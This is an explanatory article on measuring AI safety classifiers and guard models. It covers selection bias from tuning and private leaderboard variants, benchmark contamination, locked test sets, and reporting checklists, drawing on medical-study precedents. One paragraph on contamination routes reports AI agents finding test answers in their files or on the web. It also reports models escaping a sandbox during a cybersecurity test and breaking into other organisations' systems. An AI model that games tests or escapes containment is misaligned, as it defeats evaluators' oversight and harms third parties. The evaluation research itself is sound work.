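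These are worst-case limits. The gains that Fregonara and colleagues measured on 509 RTE items suggest a more typical figure. If such gains are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, the same search on 200 items would add about 2.0 to 4.5 points.

Bertran and colleagues also give a tighter formula for rates close to 0% or 100%, which suits false-positive rates. Suppose a classifier flags 2 of 200 acceptable prompts. If nobody had used those prompts before, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 3.6%. If the classifier were instead the seventh improvement on a one-bit Ladder, the upper limit would be about 13.8%.

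### A correct ranking can still mislead

A preserved ranking is enough for a team that only wants to pick the best of several detectors, but not for a decision that depends on an absolute rate. Suppose a company will release a system only if its classifier catches at least 90% of attacks. Two classifiers actually catch 89% and 86%, but tuning on the test items raises their measured rates by 2 points, to 91% and 88%. The company picks the better classifier but releases the system even though that classifier's true rate is below 90%.

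The replicated image benchmarks have the same limitation. The models' rankings held up, but their accuracy on the new images was up to 15% lower. Even if overfitting caused none of that drop, anyone relying on the old figure would have overestimated how well the models would do. A similar drop in a safety classifier could mean many more missed attacks, even if the classifier still outperformed the others.

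### Twenty-seven private variants

Teams can also use a public test to choose between finished models, then publish only the result they like. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The site turns the votes into scores like chess ratings. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

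"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that companies could test several unreleased variants of a model on Chatbot Arena without publishing all the scores. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 over the three months studied. A company that releases the variant with the highest score benefits from selection bias, and readers don't know how many variants it tried.

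Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names to measure the effect. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. They also simulated the gain from testing more variants, but reported its size inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

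LMArena, which operates the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. The operators say any provider may test private variants, within the site's capacity, and that they published their policy in March 2024. They object that the simulated gain depends on a variance the researchers chose arbitrarily, and estimate the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. They also point out that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between them was ordinary noise.

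LMArena is right about the noise, but this doesn't answer the objection, because noise causes selection bias. The identical copies had 95% intervals of about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. If a company tested 27 equally good variants with that much noise, the best score would be about 21 points too high on average. LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 variants would fit a standard error of about 5, which is plausible with more votes per model. So the two sides' real-world figures are compatible, and the simulated 100 points is probably much too high for equally good variants.

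LMArena also argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model, and that private testing does this. When the variants really differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, said an earlier statement from the site avoided the main issue. If companies can submit dozens of models and publish only the best score, they have an incentive to game the leaderboard, and the public loses useful information about the models that did worse. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every variant's score and limiting how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three.

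LMArena's strongest argument is that new votes keep arriving after the release, and these dilute the bias because they played no part in choosing the variant. If the first 3,000 votes made a score 11 points too high, another 3,000 would cut the error to about 5.5 points. When a company has tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena plans to mark the released model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes.

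Unlike a leaderboard that keeps collecting votes, a fixed set of safety prompts gets no new data that could correct a biased score. If a company privately tested 27 classifiers on the same 200 prompts and published only the best score, the upward bias would remain.

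## What if the test items are in the model's training data?

Probes, prompted evaluations and language-model graders all depend on a language model that was trained before the developer drew any folds. If its training data included the evaluation items, or close copies of them, the items are contaminated. No way of splitting them can fix this, because contamination affects the inner and outer folds equally.

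### Six points in every fold

Suppose a developer has 200 harmful prompts and wants to know how often a model refuses them. Sixty of the prompts were in the model's training data along with refusals, and the model now refuses every one of them. It refuses only 80% of prompts it has never seen. The developer tunes a system prompt by nested cross-validation with five outer folds of 40 prompts. On average, each fold contains 12 leaked prompts and 28 new ones, so its expected refusal rate is

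(12 × 100% + 28 × 80%)/40 = 86%

In general, if a share *c* of the items leaked and each of those gains *g* points, every fold has the same expected bias:

bias = *c* × *g*

Here *c* is 30% and *g* is 20 points, so the bias is 6 points. If choosing the system prompt adds 2 points of selection bias, flat cross-validation gives about 88% and nested cross-validation about 86%. If the selection bias is close to zero, both give 86%, and the developer may wrongly conclude from the agreement that 86% is correct.

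Contamination can also change which candidate wins. If a developer is choosing between graders built on different language models, each grader has its own *c* × *g*. A contaminated grader that is right 78% of the time on new replies, with a bias of 6 points, will tend to beat an uncontaminated one that is right 82% of the time. The contaminated grader has the same advantage in the inner folds, the outer folds and any test set drawn from the same leaked collection.

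### How test items get into training data

Many test items enter the training data through web crawls. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists benchmark files copied from public repositories, as well as blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. People also paste test questions into chatbots, and developers may later train on those conversations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, reports that WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, overlaps with safety evaluations.

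Test items can also enter the training data through safety training, because public lists of harmful prompts are convenient for teaching a model to refuse. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, warns that test sets may leak into this kind of fine-tuning.

Developers of guard models, which are downloadable safety classifiers, also train them on the benchmarks later used to test them. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) trains harm monitors on 2,000 harmful prompts, including 250 from AdvBench, 135 from HarmBench and 133 from StrongREJECT, all well-known public test sets. The study keeps near-copies together on the same side of its own split, but anyone who later tests these monitors on HarmBench will be testing them partly on their training data.

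Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, describe an accidental case. They trained a classifier for harmful Polish text, then compared its training data with six public benchmarks. The training data contained 899 of the 900 items in one benchmark, PL-Guard. The classifier had an F1 of 0.997 on PL-Guard, compared with 0.56 to 0.67 on four other benchmarks after the team removed matching items. The difference isn't an estimate of *g*, because the benchmarks define harm differently. One of them counts profane posts as acceptable if moderators left them up.

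Górski and colleagues could make PL-Guard usable again by retraining their classifier without it. Someone who only downloads the finished classifier can't do that, just as a probe developer can't retrain the language model.

Copies of test items in the training data can also come from another model. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, synthetic data and samples distilled from other models can remain after a developer deletes the original questions.

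It isn't always clear what counts as a copy. Górski and colleagues generated training prompts, partly with a language model, in the style of the benchmark Gadzi Język, which consists mostly of commands to help with crimes. None of the benchmark's 520 items appeared word for word in the training data, but without the synthetic prompts, the average F1 across five categories of harm fell from 0.633 to 0.472. Real attackers write commands too, so training on such prompts may simply be good practice, but the benchmark no longer measures how well the classifier handles an unfamiliar style.

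### Contamination can make a model look safer or more dangerous

In the example with 200 prompts, the model had memorised refusals, so it looked safer than it was. Memorisation can also make a model look less safe than it is. If the training data included a forum post with a successful jailbreak and the model's full reply, the model might be more likely to comply with that prompt. On a test of dangerous knowledge, memorised answers would make a model look more capable, and therefore more dangerous, than it is. On a test of harmless requests that sound harmful, memorised helpful answers would make it look less overcautious than it is.

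How leakage biases a probe depends on which class leaked. If the harmful prompts come from old public sets and the acceptable ones are newly written, a probe could learn to separate text that is familiar to the model from text that isn't. It would then do well in every fold but miss new attacks. If both classes leaked equally, familiarity alone wouldn't help the probe separate them.

### Small models that beat the leaderboard

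In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models on test data to see how far scores could rise. They used HELM-lite, a public collection of ten tests in subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics. Their models had fewer than 250 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

Researchers trained a 69-million-parameter model on the test items from nine of the ten tests on a public leaderboard. It beat the leaderboard's best score on all nine, including 88.5% against 80.9% on MMLU, a broad exam, and 99.5% against 75.7% on a legal test. On the tenth, OpenBookQA, it scored zero, while the leaderboard's best model scored 97.2%. Guessing would get about a quarter of those questions right, so the model probably didn't even answer in the right form.

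This shows that a model can score high on a public test without having any useful ability, but it doesn't show how large the bias typically is. Every item in the nine tests leaked, and the researchers trained the models for up to 100 passes through the data to make them memorise the items. They also didn't test HELM's safety measures, such as toxicity.

### Public and newly written safety prompts

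A more realistic approach is to compare a model's results on public items with those on items it can't have seen. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) made this comparison for ten guard models, using 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

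The two sets had different mixes of prompts, though. About 93% of the new prompts were harmful, compared with about 62% of the public ones, so a guard that rarely flags anything would do worse on the new set even without contamination. Young's figures for harmful and benign prompts make it possible to work out roughly what share of the harmful prompts each guard caught:

| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
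|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–85% | 37–44% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The mix of prompts could explain LlamaGuard's entire drop of 26 points, because LlamaGuard caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. The mix can't explain the drops in Qwen3Guard and WildGuard. These two models may have been trained on the public prompts or similar ones, but they may also rely on explicit wording that the new prompts lack.

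Young wrote the new prompts to sound like legitimate business or research questions, and acknowledges that the gap doesn't prove contamination. Some labels are also debatable. One example of the new prompts asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, a question many people would consider harmless.

Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) compared rankings instead of scores in *SSP-Bench*. They ranked 24 models on new harmful prompts generated from a database of real AI incidents. This ranking had almost no agreement with the models' ranking on nine existing safety tests (Kendall's τ = −0.016). That is weak evidence of contamination, because two of the nine tests measured whether a model's output contains harmful language rather than whether the model refuses. With only the seven refusal tests, τ rose to 0.670.

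The new prompts still showed differences between models that the old tests didn't. In the Gemma 3 family, the safety score on the new prompts fell from 93.8% for the smallest model to 85.5% for the largest. That gap is 8.3 points, compared with 1.1 points on the old tests. Scores on the old tests were close to 100%, which left little room for differences whether or not the items had leaked. Deniz and colleagues also selected new prompts on which models disagreed, so absolute scores on the new prompts aren't comparable with those on the old tests.

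A clean model can help to separate leakage from difficulty. If the new items are harder, it will do worse on them too, and its drop can be subtracted:

estimated *g* = (public − new, tested model) − (public − new, clean model)

*CoEval* (2026) tried this on a small language model that the researchers had trained to memorise 200 public science questions. The model scored 100% on those and 74% on 100 new ones, a drop of 26 points. The clean base model scored 62.5% and 53%, a drop of 9.5 points. The difference between the drops gives an estimated gain from memorisation of about 16 points. This calculation works only if one model is known to be clean and the new questions are harder by the same amount for both models.

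### Gains on items that never leaked

If developers know which items leaked, they can compare those with the rest of the benchmark. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) makes this comparison for its own guard model. About a tenth of the items in the S-Eval attack set used jailbreak templates that were also in the training data. The guard caught 99.6% of these attacks and 78.4% of the others. With *c* = 10% and *g* = 21.2 points, the bias would be 2.1 points, though part of the gap may arise because attacks that use these templates are easier to detect. On another benchmark, Aegis-2.0, removing 199 prompts that exactly matched training data left the F1 at 0.823.

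Such comparisons assume that training on the leaked items didn't improve the model's results on the others. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues found that it can (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, 2026). They split MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, into two halves of 125 items. For each item in one half, they wrote four new versions with the same underlying logic, and they mixed these 500 versions into 10,000 training examples. They based the rate per item on what they had found for another benchmark in real training data. They then compared the models trained on this mix with models trained on clean data.

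When gains spread, the formula needs a second term. If *s* is the gain on items that didn't leak, then

bias = *c* × *g* + (1 − *c*) × *s*

Half the items had copies, so *c* is 50%. The table gives the gains in percentage points after ten passes through the training data, and the bias for the whole test. The last column gives the bias a developer would infer by comparing the two halves and assuming *s* is zero.

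| Model | Gain on copied items | Gain on other items | Bias over all items | Bias inferred from the two halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.9 | 11.4 | 14 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 | 9.9 | 12 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.3 | 11.4 | 13 | 2 |

Removing the copied items would therefore leave most of the bias in place. Part of Olmo's gain comes from the clean model getting worse late in training, but the two Qwen models improved even with clean data. The Aegis-2.0 result is also less reassuring than it looks, because training on the 199 matched prompts may have raised the score on the other prompts.

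Spiesberger and colleagues didn't test safety prompts, where such a spread might be welcome. A model that learns from 60 harmful prompts to refuse other harmful prompts has become safer. The score is misleading only if the improvement doesn't extend beyond the benchmark. To check this, they recommend also reporting the score on a different test of the same ability. In their experiment, Olmo didn't improve on a second set of mystery stories, but this is weak evidence because its score there was near chance.

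### Looking for leaked items

Some benchmark authors put a canary string in their files, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find those files and filter them out of training data. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could all reproduce one such string. This shows that the models were trained on some text containing the string, but that text could have been a blog post about the benchmark rather than the test items. The filter also misses any copy of the items that lacks the string. Canary strings are easy to add, but they depend on the cooperation of everyone who copies the data or trains on it.

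An overlap search looks for long runs of words or characters that a test item shares with the training data. It requires access to that data, and *SDEval* (2025) points out that many developers keep it private. Even with access, a search can miss much of the overlap. Oblakov and colleagues had tried to remove Aegis-2.0 prompts before training, yet 21.3% of the test prompts still overlapped with the training data. The search found overlap for 27.1% of a set of Russian prompt injections but only 0.07% of an English translation of the same attacks, because it compared words within one language.

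Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much such searches miss for two programming benchmarks. They used a language model to find training examples that posed the same problem as a test item in different words, then applied the filters that AI companies have described. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of these reworded examples. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a search that also accepts similar words and lists 36 suspected cases that exact matching missed.

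A developer can test for memorisation without the training data, by giving the model the first half of an item to see whether it reproduces the rest, or by comparing its results on the original and a reworded version. Exact reproduction is strong evidence that the model saw the text, but a failure to reproduce it proves little, because the model may have learned from paraphrases without memorising any wording. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that a drop on reworded items doesn't prove memorisation, since the rewording may have made them harder.

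### Private, newer and rewritten items

Keeping the items private prevents most direct leaks. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, publishes a leaderboard and a few sample questions but not the test itself. However, outsiders then can't check the items or labels. Testing a commercial model can also leak private prompts, because its provider receives them and might keep them.

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that keeping a test private closes only one of five routes to contamination. One of their examples is a private set of genetics questions based on published case reports. The questions never leaked, but the model may have been trained on the reports. It may also have learned facts that researchers discovered after the period a question is about, or trained on so many similar questions that it recognises the pattern.

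In the fifth route, an AI agent finds the answers in its files or on the web during the test. Clean training data does not prevent this, so testers have to restrict the agent's access and read its transcripts. Isolation can still fail. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and broke into other organisations' systems, though accounts differ on whether they reached an answer key.

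Items written after a model's training data was collected can't have leaked into it. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) uses this principle to compare language models by how well they predict newly published text. Safety teams can write new prompts for each model, but a new prompt may still follow an old template. Later models may also train on these prompts. Replacing them makes it harder to tell whether models are improving or the questions are getting easier. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends keeping some fixed items for comparison over time and refreshing the rest.

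Rewriting old items takes less work, but it protects only against memorised wording. In Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment, training on rewritten copies raised scores on the originals. Rewriting can also change what an item tests. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* used a language model to make harmless requests sound alarming. Without strict limits, the model filled every request with violent words or changed what the request asked for, so the researchers let it change only one or two words or phrases.

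*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) proposes that benchmark developers publish the internal numbers a language model computes after reading each question, instead of the question's text. The model can answer from these numbers, but ordinary training requires the text. Other models would need the numbers translated into their own internal numbers, and translation errors could change their answers.

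For a team testing its own classifier, newly written prompts are probably the best of these options if they resemble the public ones in difficulty and in the share that are harmful. Otherwise, the team can't tell whether a lower score on the new prompts comes from contamination.

### Why a classical patient study didn't have this problem

In a classical omics study, the classifier learns only from the patients in the study, so nested folds can keep it from learning anything about the patients it will be tested on.

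Duplicate samples are the closest traditional equivalent. The same patient's data can appear in two public collections, as in the rheumatoid arthritis study, where two of the four cohorts shared patients. A researcher who trains on one and tests on the other would then get too high a score. But because the researcher has both collections, they can look for matching measurements, remove the duplicates and train again.

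Omics researchers face a similar problem when they use biological models pretrained on large public databases. If a model that produces features for a classifier was pretrained on a study's samples, dividing those samples into folds doesn't remove their influence on the model. The resulting boost to the classifier's measured performance might be small if the pretraining didn't include the patients' diagnoses, but cross-validation on those samples couldn't measure it. The researchers would need patients whose data weren't used in pretraining, just as a safety team needs prompts that weren't in the language model's training data.

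## When is a locked test set better, and what should a report disclose?

Prompts that can't have been in a language model's training data take a lot of work to write, so a safety team with a few hundred of them has to choose between spreading them across the folds of a nested cross-validation and putting them in a locked test set. The team opens a locked test set only once, after it has fixed every choice about the classifier.

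### One lock or five

*Predicting recovery following stroke* calls a locked test set a "lock box" and describes nested cross-validation as using one for each outer fold.

The table compares the two methods for a developer who has 200 labelled prompts and wants to train a probe on the best of 32 layers. The locked set holds a fifth of the prompts, and the true accuracy is 80%.

| | Nested cross-validation | Locked test set |
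|---|---|---|
| Probes fitted | 966 | 161 |
| Prompts behind the reported score | 200 | 40 |
| Standard error of the score | At least 2.8 points | 6.3 points |
| What the score describes | The tuning procedure | The finished probe |

Nested cross-validation gives a more precise score than a locked test set because it uses every prompt for testing. Even if correlated errors multiplied its standard error by 1.6, the result would be only 4.5 points. But with 20,000 prompts, a locked set of 4,000 has a standard error of 0.6 points, so the extra precision from nesting is seldom worth the computation.

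Nesting is better when labels are few and expensive. If Eremija and colleagues had reserved a third of their 33 children for a locked test set, only about four of those 11 children would have been patients, and each missed patient would have lowered the true-positive rate by about 25 percentage points.

A locked test set is better for a release decision because the decision concerns one finished classifier, not the tuning procedure. But the developer has to release the same probe that was tested. Refitting it on all 200 prompts would probably improve it slightly, but the refitted probe would be untested.

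A locked test set is also better when people do the tuning, because they can't forget earlier results between folds. *Machine learning for medical imaging* warns of "overfitting by observer", in which a researcher keeps adjusting a method to raise its cross-validation score. The test folds then help choose the method. The paper cites an experiment in which such adjustments produced better-than-chance scores on random data.

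*A preregistered, open pipeline for early cerebral palsy risk assessment from infant videos* shows how a team can lock its choices as well as its data. The researchers set aside 186 infants at random and publicly registered every feature, preprocessing step and algorithm before they opened that set. The AUROC on the set was 0.77, close to the cross-validated figure. But only 19 of the infants were in the rarer class, so a standard formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.64 to 0.90. With an interval that wide, the agreement is only weak evidence that the team avoided overfitting.

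### Forty-two cancer studies

A separate test set is easier to use correctly. In *Critical Review of Published Microarray Studies for Cancer Outcome and Guidelines*, Dupuy and Simon (2007) examined in detail 42 studies from 2004 that linked gene activity to cancer outcomes. Half contained at least one of three basic statistical errors.

Twenty-eight of the 42 studies built a classifier. Fifteen of these tested it on separate patients, and none had used those patients' outcomes beforehand. The other 13 used cross-validation, and 12 had used the test patients' outcomes too early, most commonly by choosing genes on the full dataset. The comparison may make separate test sets look better than they are, because readers can't tell from a published paper how often a team checked its test set before settling on a classifier.

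The separate test sets were also small, with a median of 25 patients and a minimum of four. With 25 patients and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 8 percentage points.

Dupuy and Simon consider correct cross-validation as valid as a separate test set, but they found that adding a few independent samples to it usually caused confusion. They think a separate set is most useful when researchers have no fixed algorithm in mind. Researchers can then compare as many algorithms as they like on the training data, provided they try only one on the test set. Without a separate set, they can use nested cross-validation to choose.

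### The Duke cancer trials

A scandal at Duke University led to formal recommendations on locking. In 2006, Anil Potti and colleagues published tests that used gene activity to predict which chemotherapy drugs would work on a tumour. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), Duke researchers used such tests to guide treatment in three clinical trials, which enrolled 127 patients.

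Two statisticians, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, tried to reproduce the results and couldn't. Among other errors, they found gene lists off by one row, reversed labels for sensitive and resistant cells, and training data combined with test data. The trials stopped in October 2009 but restarted in February 2010. That July, more than 30 statisticians and bioinformatics researchers wrote to the director of the US National Cancer Institute. All three trials had ended by February 2011, and the Duke researchers retracted the 2006 paper because they couldn't reproduce crucial validation experiments.

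The researchers hadn't locked the tests before evaluating them. They reported different thresholds for breast and ovarian tumours, which the Institute of Medicine took as evidence that the model was still changing. They also didn't report whether they knew the patients' outcomes when they calculated the predictions. A lung cancer trial used one of the tests, although the researchers had reported validating it only on ovarian cancer.

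Locking the tests wouldn't have corrected the reversed labels, and some of the validation data were also corrupted. But an independent team that held the outcomes and ran the locked tests on new patients would probably have found the problem before the trials began.

The National Cancer Institute asked the Institute of Medicine to recommend a better process. The Institute of Medicine recommended that researchers fully specify the computational procedure and lock it down ("recorded and no longer changed") before the validation stage. They should confirm the test on independent samples, with the outcomes hidden where feasible, and make the data and code available. If no independent samples exist, they may in exceptional cases proceed without this confirmation, at a higher risk of failure later. If they change a test after it is ready for use in a trial, it must return to the validation stage.

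By the same rule, a safety team that retrains its classifier or moves the threshold after opening the locked set has a new classifier, so it needs new locked data. A company that retrains every month may find this too expensive, but it could use nested cross-validation for routine updates and save its locked prompts for major releases.

### Blinded tests of 18,000 models

The MAQC Consortium (2010), in *The MicroArray Quality Control (MAQC)-II study of common practices for the development*, tested how closely scores from model building match scores on locked data. Thirty-six teams built over 30,000 models from six datasets to predict 13 outcomes, such as liver damage in rats and survival in cancer patients. For the main comparison, the teams froze their models, and the organisers compared 18,060 cross-validated scores with scores on data the teams hadn't seen.

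Two of the outcomes were random labels and two were the patients' sex, but the teams didn't know this. As expected, their models predicted sex well and did no better than chance on the random labels. A safety team could include similar controls to check its own methods.

The cross-validated and blinded scores had a correlation of 0.84. For 13 models that experts had selected in advance, one per outcome, the correlation was 0.95. The consortium concluded that well-run cross-validation agrees closely with blinded testing. But the correlation is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because some outcomes were much easier to predict than others. The choice of outcome explained over 65% of the variation in the blinded scores. The correlation can also be high when every cross-validated score is too high, and most of the 13 selected models did score higher in cross-validation than in blinded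 testing.

Besides selection bias, differences between patients could have caused that gap, because the validation samples often came from later patients than the training samples did. In one neuroblastoma dataset, 9% of the training cases but 22% of the validation cases were positive for the survival outcome. The gap was much larger for some teams, and the consortium traced part of it to errors in how they chose genes and cross-validated.

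### Nesting on half the data

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) combined nested cross-validation with reserved data in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*. They used surveys of American families, from a child's birth to age nine, to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, such as height, household income and suspension from school. They had data on 4,242 families but used only half for the draft they published in October 2026.

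On that half, they ran nested cross-validation with five outer and five inner folds and tried up to 15,160 models per outcome. Most outcomes were hard to predict. The median *R*² was 0.03, where 0 means a model does no better than predicting the average and 1 means its predictions are perfect.

For 31% of outcomes, the chosen model did worse than a single-feature regression that was also among the candidates. Flat cross-validation would not have shown this, because it reports the best candidate's score, which can't be lower than the regression's.

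Cantrell and colleagues adjusted some search ranges by hand, outside the nested procedure. In trials on about 50 outcomes, they widened a setting's range when its most extreme values kept improving the inner scores. Each family held out in one outer fold is also in the inner folds of the other four, so all the families in this half could influence the ranges. The resulting bias is probably small, since a wider range adds candidates without choosing one, but the nested estimate can't measure it.

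After peer review, the researchers plan to fix all their choices and run the whole procedure once on the reserved half of the families. If the results are similar to the earlier ones, they will run it again on all 4,242 families and publish those figures. The run on the reserved half will give the less biased estimate, because the full dataset includes the families that guided the design. A team copying this plan should decide in advance how close the results must be to count as similar.

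The second run will fit new models, so it will test the procedure again. A safety team preparing a release would instead use one part of the data to compare approaches with nested cross-validation and build its classifier, then score the finished classifier on the reserved part.

### No false alarms in 300 prompts

Suppose a finished classifier raises no false alarms on 300 independent benign prompts from a locked set. If its true false-positive rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For *p* = 1%, the chance is 4.9%, so a classifier that flags one harmless request in 100 would still get a perfect result about one time in 20. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes the chance exactly 5%:

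*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

For *n* prompts with no false alarms, the 95% upper confidence limit on the false-alarm rate is roughly 3/*n*. The table gives the number of prompts needed to be 95% sure that the true rate is below a given value.

| False alarms seen | Prompts needed to show a rate below 1% | Prompts needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 473 | About 4,700 |
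| 2 | 628 | About 6,300 |

These are minimum sizes, and a good classifier can easily fail a test this small. A classifier with a true alarm rate of 0.05% has only a 22% chance of raising no alarms on 3,000 prompts. With 20,000 prompts, it can raise up to 12 alarms and still pass at a limit of 0.1%, which gives it a 79% chance of passing.

The prompts also have to be independent. If the 300 prompts were 30 requests in ten wordings each, and all the wordings of a request passed or failed together, the upper limit would be 9.5% instead of 1%.

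The same formula applies to missed attacks. A classifier that catches all 50 attacks in a locked set could still miss up to 5.8% of similar attacks.

### What to disclose

A team should record its choices as it makes them. The MAQC Consortium found it almost impossible to reconstruct them afterwards, and even a detailed standard description missed many important settings.

The table lists what a report should disclose, filled in for an invented probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks.

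| Disclosure | Entry for the invented probe |
|---|---|
| What was chosen | A program chose the layer, penalty strength and threshold. Two developers chose the type of probe and the definition of "harmful". |
| On which items | 600 harmful prompts from six public sources and 4,000 harmless prompts from January to March traffic. |
| From how many candidates | Three types of probe, each with 320 combinations of layer and penalty. The developers also tried four definitions of "harmful". |
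| Who saw the scores | Both developers saw all the cross-validation scores. A colleague kept the locked set and ran the frozen probe on it once. |
| How the folds were grouped | By source for harmful prompts and by user for harmless ones, in both loops. |
| Where the threshold came from | The fourth-highest of the 4,000 harmless prompts' inner-fold scores, for an expected false-positive rate of 0.1%. |
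| What is known of contamination | Four of the six sources are older than the language model's training data and may be in it. The developers couldn't search that data. |

The locked set held 3,000 harmless prompts from April, each from a different new user, and 200 harmful prompts that outside writers produced after the language model's training ended. The probe raised two false alarms, a rate of 0.07% with a 95% upper limit of 0.21%. It caught 164 of the 200 harmful prompts, or 82%, with a 95% interval of 76% to 87%.

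These entries help a reader interpret the results. For example, the developers aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but the locked set was too small to show they had achieved it. They also settled the definition of "harmful" by hand after seeing scores, so a nested estimate from the 4,600 development prompts could be slightly too high. The locked-set score doesn't have that bias, provided its labels follow the final definition.

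Existing checklists cover many of these facts. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) has 32 items for scientific studies that use machine learning. Researchers who follow it have to explain where the data came from, how they split it, how they chose and tuned the reported model, how they kept test data out of preprocessing, and how they handled duplicates and related samples. It draws on three earlier checklists, which cover prediction models in health (TRIPOD), AI in medical imaging (CLAIM), and papers submitted to the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Dupuy and Simon offer 40 dos and don'ts, including opening the test set only once and reporting the results of every algorithm tried.

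REFORMS has no item on who saw the scores or where the threshold came from. Its item on duplicates could cover contamination, but only if researchers include the language model's training data in the check. Kapoor and colleagues also designed REFORMS for scientific claims, not for commercial prediction systems, so a safety team would have to add these questions itself.

The answers can be short. In their REFORMS checklist for the life-outcomes study, Cantrell and colleagues disclosed in one sentence that they replaced missing values within each outer training set before making the inner folds. A reader can infer from this that the inner scores might be slightly too high, but that this step didn't bias the reported scores.
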